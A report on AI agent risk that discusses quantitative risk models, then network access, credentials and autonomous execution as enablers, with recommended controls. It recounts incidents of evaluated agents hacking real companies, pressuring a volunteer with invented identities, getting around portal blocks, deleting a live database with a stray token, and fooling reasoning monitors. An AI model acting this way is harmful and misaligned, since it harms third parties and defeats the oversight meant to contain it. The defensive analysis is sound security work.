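The nearest working precedent is a study of cyberattacks by people who use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, presents nine models of such attacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates an expected loss in dollars per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

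They break the chance of success down by MITRE ATT&CK tactic, and every tactic must succeed. Within a tactic, techniques can combine through AND gates, OR gates or CHOICE gates, where any of several techniques would work but the attacker can try only one. The coding agent faces a CHOICE gate if the company reacts to a first failed attempt quickly enough to prevent another, because the agent then has to choose between buying and hijacking compute. Its best chance of getting compute falls from 0.154 to 0.1, the same reduction as from blocking funds.

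Murray and colleagues first used past attacks to estimate the risk without AI. They then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking tasks from two existing test suites, up to a given difficulty. Because each of the experts' estimates depends on the AI's test score, the score is partly a common parent of the steps.

Nine experts estimated one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. The work was slow because each expert had to make about 50 estimates and give a range for every one. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model prompted to play five kinds of security expert. A computer then repeatedly drew values from these ranges and combined them to produce a distribution of possible losses.

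In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected loss. The two decreases, in espionage and in ransomware against large companies, may partly be artefacts, because the language model often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline had, which pulled down the averages. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were much higher than the language model's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The two groups roughly agreed on probabilities, but the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

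Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider them more useful for comparisons. Their models leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response, which is a serious gap for anyone choosing controls. Still, Murray and colleagues have shown that a team can use the method to get from a scenario to a dollar figure, and that someone who disagrees with the result can find which estimate led to it.

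### Whether loss of control can be quantified

SaferAI's researchers also want the method to cover loss of control. They acknowledge that loss of control has no baseline without AI, and that reports of AI incidents are too scarce for robust statistics. Carlucci and colleagues went further in June 2026, arguing that every stage of the method fails for loss of control because there is no established way to divide loss of control into steps, no catastrophic event has ever happened, and propensity tests are too immature to supply the inputs.

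The lack of agreed steps is the least serious problem for a single company, because the company needs a tree only for its own agent on its own network, and nobody else has to accept that tree. A regulator comparing several developers needs a common tree. The EU *Code of Practice* calls for state-of-the-art risk modelling by developers, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define this and that there is no consensus on what it means.

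At least one paper has tried to address propensity. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* scored 13 models on misaligned motive, harmful capability and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. It compared the results with failure rates in 400 simulated cases. The correlation was 0.84 across the 13 models and 0.57 across individual scenarios, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

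This is evidence that cheap tests can help rank models, but the score is not a probability that a company could put into its tree. Some of the simulations pushed the agent towards the harmful act. In one published example, the agent's instructions were to keep a hidden copy of malware that it was supposed to destroy. A failure there may be better evidence of obedience than of what the model would do unprompted. Better simulations may not fully solve the problem, since Uuk and colleagues suspect that researchers cannot responsibly test the most dangerous properties under fully realistic conditions.

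Events since the paper was published might help most with the lack of precedents. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and developers have disclosed other intrusions since. Analysts can now compare their trees with real sequences of actions, and may have to restore branches that had been dismissed as far-fetched. The incidents are also evidence of what agents will do outside a simulation, at least under the conditions in which they happened.

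They are not enough to estimate a rate. Carlucci and colleagues were writing about catastrophic events, and none has happened yet. Even for smaller intrusions, an analyst would need to know how many comparable runs ended without one. If developers published that number and exactly one run had led to an intrusion, the 90% confidence interval for the expected number of intrusions in that many runs would still run from about 0.05 to 4.7, a roughly ninetyfold range. The next model may also behave differently from the one that caused the incident.

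So the objection to a single probability for loss of control still stands, but the objection to breaking it into steps is weaker than it was in June. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on how severe the harm from whole categories of AI risk might be over five years. Such surveys may help a government set priorities, but a company cannot use them to decide whether to move its weights or cap its cloud budget.

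Carlucci and colleagues don't rank the hazards they find, because severity and likelihood estimates based on public documents would seem more reliable than they are. They leave the ranking to people at a developer with access to its incident history and monitoring records. The company with the coding agent, for example, can measure how often the agent tries to open files outside its task and how long staff take to answer an alert on a Saturday.

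## Network access

The company's coding agent has an internet connection so that it can download software packages. It can use the same connection to read most of the web, including passwords that people have published by accident, and to send requests to other people's computers, some of which are badly protected. It can also leave messages where other agents will find them and move data out of the company. Nobody has to approve these uses separately, because they all come with the connection.

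A network connection also makes the other enablers easier to obtain. An agent with no money or outside accounts can look for both online, whereas in a sealed sandbox (a computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it), it has only what its operator put there.

### Five degrees of access

| Degree | What the agent can reach | What still passes | What happens if someone misconfigures it |
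|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside, except the model that runs it | Requests to the model and its answers | The agent may have the open internet without anyone noticing |
| Local mirror | Copies of approved files on an internal server | Anything in those files, including malicious code that nobody spotted | The server may fetch new files from the internet on request |
| Allowlist | A fixed list of outside addresses | Anything the listed sites let a visitor do | One entry that is too broad lets in sites that nobody meant to approve |
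| Filtering proxy | Outside sites, through a machine that inspects each request | Anything the filter's rules do not catch | Traffic that goes around the proxy escapes the rules altogether |
| Open internet | Any public address | Everything | No network barrier remains to fail, so safety depends on monitoring and on other people's defences |

A local mirror cuts the agent off from the internet only if someone fills it in advance. Many package servers instead download a missing file when a user asks for it, which lets the agent choose what an internet-connected machine fetches. Such a service is a form of network access, as is a search tool or a second agent with looser limits. Each sends out the agent's request and returns text written by strangers. A flaw in the service may also open the rest of its internet connection to the agent. According to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, the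 control that failed in the Hugging Face intrusion was a package proxy of this kind.

A shared service also connects the agents that use it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, starts from a package cache used by separately sandboxed training runs. Replace the cache with email or shared documents, and the training runs with people's personal agents, and "you have exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". (A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself.)

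An allowlist limits where the agent connects but not what it does there. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is an obvious entry for a coding agent, yet anyone with an account can use it to publish files and write to strangers. A filtering proxy can, for example, allow downloads from GitHub but refuse uploads. Filtering can also fail. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, the news agency IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

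Outbound connections need their own limits. A firewall that blocks only inbound connections, those started from outside, does not stop downloads and uploads that the agent starts. The company therefore has to decide where the agent may connect, what kinds of request it may make and how much it may send. Loose outbound rules can even let outsiders get around the inbound ones. OpenAI (2026) describes a test in which one of its models used an outside service to make a server in the test environment reachable from the public internet.

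Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills for their developers, adds in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that most security systems protect an organisation from threats, while few tools protect third parties from an automated attacker inside that organisation. Several AI developers learned of this gap in 2026 through tests that Irregular had built.

### Test environments left open by mistake

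Developers often measure hacking skill with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

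- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched that of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live business data. This happened in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
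- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The internet connection was open, so none of the models had to break out of anything to get online. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, and both Anthropic and Irregular believed this. People tend to notice quickly when a connection is too restrictive, because it stops somebody's work, but a connection that is too open produces no error message to alert them.

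Mythos 5 also tried and failed to get money for one of the steps towards publishing its package, then found a free way to complete that step. Lack of money delayed the model, but only the network connection was essential to everything that followed.

Reading a sample of the records afterwards was unlikely to reveal the problem. Anthropic has since said that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including at least one of the six. Irregular reports that such incidents happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine before the first run could have exposed the open connection.

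In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it found in August in transcripts that the earlier full search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complains that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. The timing supports this complaint, since Anthropic began looking two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The two victims it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

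The same supplier's tests affected other developers. OpenAI says that one of its models exploited a real website because of a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular told NPR (2026) that this was the same kind of incident as Anthropic's, but Meta would not say more about what its model did.

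On 18 September, Google confirmed a newspaper report that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said that Gemini had stopped itself each time before doing further damage. The company saw no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended.

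That gives the checks too much credit, because Gemini stopped only after it had got in, and a model that stops once may not do so again. Anthropic reran its own research model, the one that had stopped, from various points in the transcript, and in most of the reruns it kept attacking. Google's model may be more reliable, but its reliability would not have mattered if the connection had been closed.

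These cases share a supplier, so they are weaker evidence about the industry than four separate failures would be. Irregular attributes the disclosures to a single scenario, in which the fictional company's name matched a real domain. But Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different scenarios, so the matching name cannot explain them all. The incidents had unintended internet access in common.

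Anthropic initially thought that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Its later experiments gave mixed support for this. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that its environment was real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Instructions are easy to give and worth including, but they cannot replace blocking internet access.

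### A test with the internet switched on

According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) knowingly allowed its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with a new one, and ran seven models on the two ranges in 122 runs. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block prohibited hacking, to measure the models' full capabilities.

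In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the cases caused real-world harm, although it acknowledges that several attempts nearly succeeded.

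The runs were separate on AISI's own machines, but the agents also used the internet to reach one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that an agent based on another developer's model had left in public.

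The 8% of runs with unsanctioned actions is not a rate for ordinary use, because the public versions of these models have their classifiers switched on. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, though agents misbehaved in other runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. The 19 actions were not independent, since most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that their targets were real.

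The 8% also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, because AISI opened the connection in every run, while Anthropic counted all the runs in which Claude could have obtained access. AISI's test does show how much more access it granted than it needed to. The agents needed to download tools, and a mirror or a download-only proxy might have been enough for that, but they could contact anyone. The sandbox itself held, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's own systems.

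### Controls and what they cost

The evidence most strongly favours default denial, a form of least privilege in which an agent starts with no connection. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its cyber evaluations now run by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for it stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic also blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access rather than assume it.

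For evaluators, the main drawback of restricting network access is that tests become less realistic. Real attackers use the internet, so Irregular argues that some scenarios "lose fidelity" without it. This can also reduce safety, because a test that underestimates a model's abilities could lead its developer to release it with too few safeguards. For a software company, the restriction is mostly inconvenient. Somebody has to maintain the mirror, and the agent sometimes has to wait for a package that the mirror lacks. Other agents cannot work offline at all. The bakery's social media agent, for example, needs access to one site, but not to the rest of the web.

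Default denial works only if the connection is actually closed, so someone other than the person who set up the environment should test it from inside. Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also wants them to first have the model try to escape under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Irregular intends to check repeatedly that its fictional company names have not become real domains.

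All this takes time, and Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Its customers also need a way to confirm that it has done the checks. A critic quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, objected that Irregular's post gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the fixes and offered outsiders no criteria for verifying improvements.

Alerts are the next line of defence. AISI noticed its incident because general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents' unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions while an evaluation runs. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

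Network alerts produce more false alarms when a test involves a lot of legitimate traffic. In a hacking test with internet access, nearly everything looks suspicious, and Irregular says existing monitors flag most of the legitimate activity. Staff then have to review false alarms, and automatic blocking can end useful runs. In a sealed environment, the rule can simply be to stop the run if there is any outside connection other than the one to the model. Network alerts also don't depend on the agent's explanation of what it is doing. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

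Outbound volume limits have the least support from these incidents, since none of the published accounts describes one stopping anything. The case for them rests mostly on arithmetic. If the coding agent may send 100 megabytes a day, it would need 10,000 days to send a one-terabyte file of model weights. A thousand agents with the same allowance could send it in ten days by sharing the work, so the company should also cap the total. But a password or several hundred database rows would fit easily within one agent's daily limit. The cap would cause little trouble for an agent that mostly sends small code changes. An agent that uploads large test files would reach it regularly, and staff would have to decide each time whether to raise it.

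## Credentials and permissions

Even with most outside addresses blocked, the coding agent has to reach a few systems, such as the server that stores the company's code. What it can do there depends on its credentials, such as tokens. A token is a string of characters that a service issues to a program so the program can make requests without a person's password.

The agent can use credentials the company gives it, credentials it may find in files, settings or old messages, and credentials held by programs that act on its output. For example, if the company's build server automatically runs whatever code the agent saves, and that server holds the cloud key, the agent can use the key without seeing it.

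One credential often gives access to another. To work out what an agent could access, the company can start with the credentials it gave the agent, add every credential that these would let the agent read or use, and repeat until there are no more to add. For example, a token for one repository (a project's code and its history) might let the agent read a settings file that contains a database password. The database server might in turn hold the key to the backups.

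### One request, step by step

Suppose the agent wants to save a corrected file to the repository.

1. **Identity:** the request names the account that is making it.
2. **Authentication:** the server checks the token to confirm that the request comes from someone who holds that account's credential.
3. **Authorisation:** the server looks up whether the account may write to this repository.
4. **Action:** the server saves the file.
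5. **Log:** the server records which account did what, and when.

Many services accept a token from whoever presents it, so a token the agent finds in a forgotten file works as well as one the company issued to it. Successful authentication therefore doesn't establish that the agent was supposed to have the token.

Authorisation has to happen outside the model, because a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions leaves the model to decide whether to allow its own requests. *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), from the US standards agency NIST, separates the component that decides on a request from the one that enforces the decision, and neither should be the program requesting access. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper proposes a project on applying existing identity standards to agents, so it does not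 yet give companies a standard to follow.

### Two ways to let an agent fix a test suite

The company asks its agent to fix a test suite, a set of automated checks on one program. A developer could lend the agent a full account, or the company could issue a token that allows reading and writing in one repository for an hour. Either is enough for the task, but the token would limit what the agent could do if it went beyond the task.

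| Action beyond the task | Developer's full account | One-hour token for one repository |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the tests so that they pass | Possible | Possible |
| Change unrelated code in the same repository | Possible | Possible |
| Read other projects and any passwords left in them | Possible wherever the developer has access | Refused |
| Delete the repository | Possible if the developer may | Refused |
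| Create a new key for later use | Possible | Refused |
| Come back tomorrow | Possible until someone cancels the access | Refused, though earlier changes remain |
| Leave a clear record | The log names the developer | The log names the agent and the task |

If the agent does five such tasks a week, its one-hour tokens are valid for a total of 260 hours a year, while the developer's account works for all 8,760. If the developer can open 40 repositories, the full account provides 350,400 repository-hours of access, about 1,350 times as much as the tokens. This ratio measures exposure rather than risk, because an agent with a valid token can do damage in seconds.

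The first two rows show what the token cannot prevent. The agent needs to write to the repository, so the company has to check what it writes. A rule on the server can require another person's approval before new code enters the main version. The build server should also not have access to the cloud key when it runs unapproved code, since otherwise the agent could use the narrow token to submit code that gets into the cloud account.

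### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

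The agent looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete storage volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups stored with the database. PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars but the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

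Crane wrote this before anyone knew whether the data could be recovered. Railway later recovered it, according to the provider's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that every one had full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower types existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. Crane overstated the problem, but he was partly right, because the narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists mostly limit where a token works, for instance to one project or environment. A token for managing live customers' domains would probably have had to work in the live environment, where it might still have been able to delete data. PocketOS also needed a limit on which operations the token could perform.

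PocketOS also had written rules against destructive actions. The rule the agent later quoted was about commands in git, which tracks versions of code, so it did not literally cover a storage volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, although Crane calls this one a confession. If the explanation is right, the deletion was a mistake, and a refusal from Railway's server might have been enough to stop it.

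Before the PocketOS incident, Railway gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but deletions through the API, the interface that programs use, were immediate. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked about an API deletion from 13 April, and an employee replied that it was permanent. After the incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the API. The company has also delayed the deletion of backups.

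That delay would have helped PocketOS more than any other control, since it would have worked even if nobody knew about the stray token. But it helps only with things a provider can restore. If the agent had tried to copy the customers' data to a public site, PocketOS would have needed to have limited the token to managing domains or kept it where the agent couldn't find it.

### Putting the controls into practice

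In its guidance on AI for cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, names excessive system access as one way that poorly designed AI systems create new attack paths. The usual remedy is least privilege. The company lists the operations a task requires, grants the agent only those, and adds another when the agent fails for lack of it. After a month, it can compare the granted rights with the log and remove any the agent never used. Someone should review the unused rights first, because a right to undo a faulty release may go unused for months and still be essential.

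A token should also expire when its task ends. This would have helped PocketOS if the domain work was already finished, because the token the agent found would have expired. But expiry achieves little if the agent can request a new token at any time. The service that issues tokens should check that the task is still open, and the agent should not be able to open tasks for itself. Long jobs need renewals, which will sometimes fail and interrupt useful work.

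Giving each agent its own identity makes the log more useful and lets staff cut off one agent without affecting anyone else. If ten agents share a developer's account, staff may hesitate to stop one, because doing so stops all ten and locks out the developer. Separate identities mean more accounts to administer. Each account needs a named owner and an end date, because an account left active after its agent is retired is a stray credential.

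Secrets should stay out of the agent's environment. A coding agent that runs on a developer's machine, under the developer's account, can often read whatever the developer can, including old keys. The company can give the agent a separate machine and keep the keys on an intermediary server, which adds the right key to each request after the agent sends it. The agent can then use a key but not copy it. It can still send harmful requests, so the intermediary has to check each request before forwarding it.

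Railway offers something similar for AI tools. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the tool may use, and the service issues short-lived tokens without leaving any on disk. Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that Railway's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, because an agent can misuse a tool it has permission to use.

The company should require a second approver for acts that nobody can undo, such as publishing data or making a large payment. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, but an agent could complete some of his examples. An agent that can see a volume's name can type it into a confirmation box, and an agent with access to the owner's email can answer a confirmation message. The approver needs a credential that the agent cannot reach, and the server should show the approver the exact operation instead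 of the agent's summary. The agent could still persuade the approver, and the approval step works only if requests are rare enough for people to read them.

### Rights that nobody meant to grant

Suppose the coding agent can ask a second agent, the release agent, to publish new versions of the company's software. The release agent has permission to write to the live servers, but the coding agent doesn't. If the system checks only the release agent's permissions when it makes a request, the coding agent gains access to the live servers by asking the release agent to act for it. Security engineers call a program that lends its authority in this way a confused deputy. Nobody at the company decided to give the coding agent this access, and it would not appear in a list of the coding agent's own permissions.

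One remedy is to pass the original requester's identity along the chain and allow only actions that everyone in it is permitted to take. If U, C and R are the rights of the user, the coding agent and the release agent, the server permits only U ∩ C ∩ R. If each agent instead acts on its own rights, the chain's combined rights can approach the union of all three sets. OAuth, a widely used system for giving programs limited access on a person's behalf, partly supports this remedy. It has an extension that lets a token name both the person and the program acting for them, but the server still has to check both.

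The strict version can block legitimate work. Since the coding agent has no right to write to the live servers, it could never request a release, even of code that three people had reviewed. The company would have to create a narrower right, such as the right to request the release of approved code, and have the server verify the approval. This takes more effort than giving the release agent a powerful account, which is probably why people choose the powerful account.

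Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can edit a build server's instructions can do little damage if the server holds no secrets, and a cloud key on the server is fairly safe if only trusted staff can edit the instructions. But an agent that can edit the instructions on a server that holds the key can use the cloud account. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* warns that attackers similarly chain several minor software flaws into a serious attack.

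Reviewing permissions one at a time will not find such combinations, and reviewing every combination soon becomes impractical. Twenty permissions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It is easier to start with a few outcomes the company cannot accept, work back to the permissions each one requires, as in a fault tree, and make sure no single agent holds a complete set. Two agents that can pass work to each other should count as one for this purpose.

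Permissions also accumulate. When an agent working to a deadline fails because it lacks a permission, somebody grants it. Once the agent no longer needs the permission, no similar failure prompts anyone to remove it. Putting an expiry date on every permission counters this buildup, because a permission ends unless somebody renews it.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without any credential for it. The portal publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI was running an internal test in which the agent had to research public spending on medicine.

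Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the OpenAI agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency and turned to the Medicare portal. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent found a way around the portal's blocks.

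OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the server had carried out the model's instructions "without a private account or password". The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

The server therefore acted on the agent's requests without adequate authorisation, and the agent worked with the server's rights instead of its own. Narrower permissions on the agent's tokens would not have prevented this. The most important control was on the portal's side. Its public interface should have accepted only requests for statistics, and the software behind it should have had no right to list internal files or write new ones unless it needed to.

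Separation did limit the damage, as Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* reports that the Medicare portal was independent of the systems that handle claims, payments and personal information. The government has since switched the portal off and is moving its public data to newer platforms. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government has published 18 recommendations but not the findings of its review, so outsiders cannot check exactly which safeguard failed.

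OpenAI could also have acted. Its agent needed to look things up on the web, so closing the connection would have ended the test, but a monitor that paused the run after repeated refusals might have stopped the agent before it got in. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, and staff there first looked at the message about a day and a half later.

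Australian officials said that contacts with three other websites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared normal because they involved only public information. But Diario TI reports that Transluce, an AI research organisation, found that an agent had retrieved a public file from one of the institute's pre-release servers after the main site blocked the download. Although anyone was allowed to read the file, the agent did not have permission to fetch it from a server that the institute had not opened to the public.

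## Autonomous execution

Autonomous execution is the freedom to run code and continue unattended. It determines how much an agent does before anyone checks, within the limits set by its network access and credentials. If a person read and approved every action first, even an agent with far too much access could do little harm. Few people work this way, because an agent that waits for permission at every step saves them little time.

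### From an answer to an unattended run

Suppose an engineer at the software company asks a model without tools to fix a bug. The model returns a suggestion as text, and a bad suggestion has no effect until the engineer copies it into the program.

A program around the model removes that pause by running a loop. It carries out the action the model has chosen, returns the result and prompts the model for the next action, until the model signals that the task is finished. One instruction can then lead to hundreds of actions, and the later ones are based on results that the engineer has never seen.

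Code execution lets an agent do more with each action. An agent that can run code can do anything its account permits, rather than a single task such as looking up bug reports. A ten-line script might change 10,000 files and appear in the log as a single command. It may also keep running after the agent's loop has ended.

Memory, meaning notes the agent saves for later sessions, lets a mistake outlast the session that produced it. If the agent notes on Tuesday that it is allowed to skip the payment tests, it might skip them on Thursday, and an engineer who reads only Thursday's instructions will not see why. Restarting the agent doesn't help unless someone also clears the notes.

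An agent may also be able to start other agents and give them parts of the job. These agents work at the same time, and the engineer may see only the first agent's summary of what they did.

An agent that runs for long periods without review gets more attempts at whatever is blocking it. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of getting past a barrier and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 5% over ten attempts and about 39% over 100. A barrier that held during short sessions may therefore fail during long ones.

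### Actions before a stop

The number of actions that agents take between the start of a problem and the moment they stop is:

actions before a stop = action rate × number of agents × (detection delay + decision delay + enforcement delay)

Detection delay is the time until someone or something notices. Decision delay is the time it takes to choose to stop the agents, and enforcement delay is the time until they have actually stopped. Suppose each agent acts once every two seconds, and the three delays are 20, 8 and 2 minutes. One agent takes 900 actions in those 30 minutes, and a hundred agents take 90,000. (Carlucci and colleagues also discuss a 30-minute monitoring delay.)

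| Change | Total delay | Actions by one agent | Actions by 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 900 | 90,000 |
| Halve the action rate | 30 minutes | 450 | 45,000 |
| Make the decision automatic | 22 minutes | 660 | 66,000 |
| Detect the problem in 2 minutes | 12 minutes | 360 | 36,000 |
| Detect in 2 minutes and decide automatically | 4 minutes | 120 | 12,000 |

Detection is often the longest delay. In the AISI test with the internet switched on, staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier. At one action every two seconds, an agent could take 129,600 actions in three days and 1,800 in the final hour.

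The formula assumes a fixed number of agents. If each agent starts another every five minutes, one agent becomes 32 by the last five minutes of the half-hour, and together they take 9,450 actions instead of 900.

Large numbers of agents are already normal at some AI developers. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less time than its staff worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 times as long, according to OpenAI (2026). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports later company figures. By October, agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5 earlier in the year, and more than a tenth of researchers ran at least 16 agents at once. If agents took one action every two seconds, 5.7 workdays would contain about 82,000 actions, and a researcher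 who spent eight hours only checking them would have about a third of a second for each.

The formula counts actions but doesn't measure harm. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so cutting the time to stop it from 30 minutes to four would not have prevented the deletion. Faster stopping helps when damage builds up over many actions, such as copying a large file or scanning thousands of machines. A control on a single irreversible action has to work before the action happens.

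### How much an agent can finish alone

The best-known measure of what an AI agent could accomplish by combining these actions is METR's time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR has skilled people attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

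The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent four times as fast could finish a task that takes a person 16 hours in four hours, while the engineer who started it is asleep.

METR can no longer measure much beyond 16 hours with that set of tasks. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. When a model solves most of the available tasks, METR has few failures from which to estimate the model's limit.

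The analyst's choices then matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them could plausibly move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could mean anything from about 7 to 37 hours. The trend is more robust, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

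On 20 November, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

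Agents do less well on everyday work than the chart might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam estimates that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached four hours at the same success rate.

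Naam makes a good case that the chart overstates how useful agents are in real research. His figures are also mildly reassuring about scenarios such as autonomous replication, in which an agent has to complete a long chain of steps. They are not reassuring about accidents, because an agent can do damage while failing at its task. For example, the PocketOS agent deleted the database while it was stuck on a credential problem.

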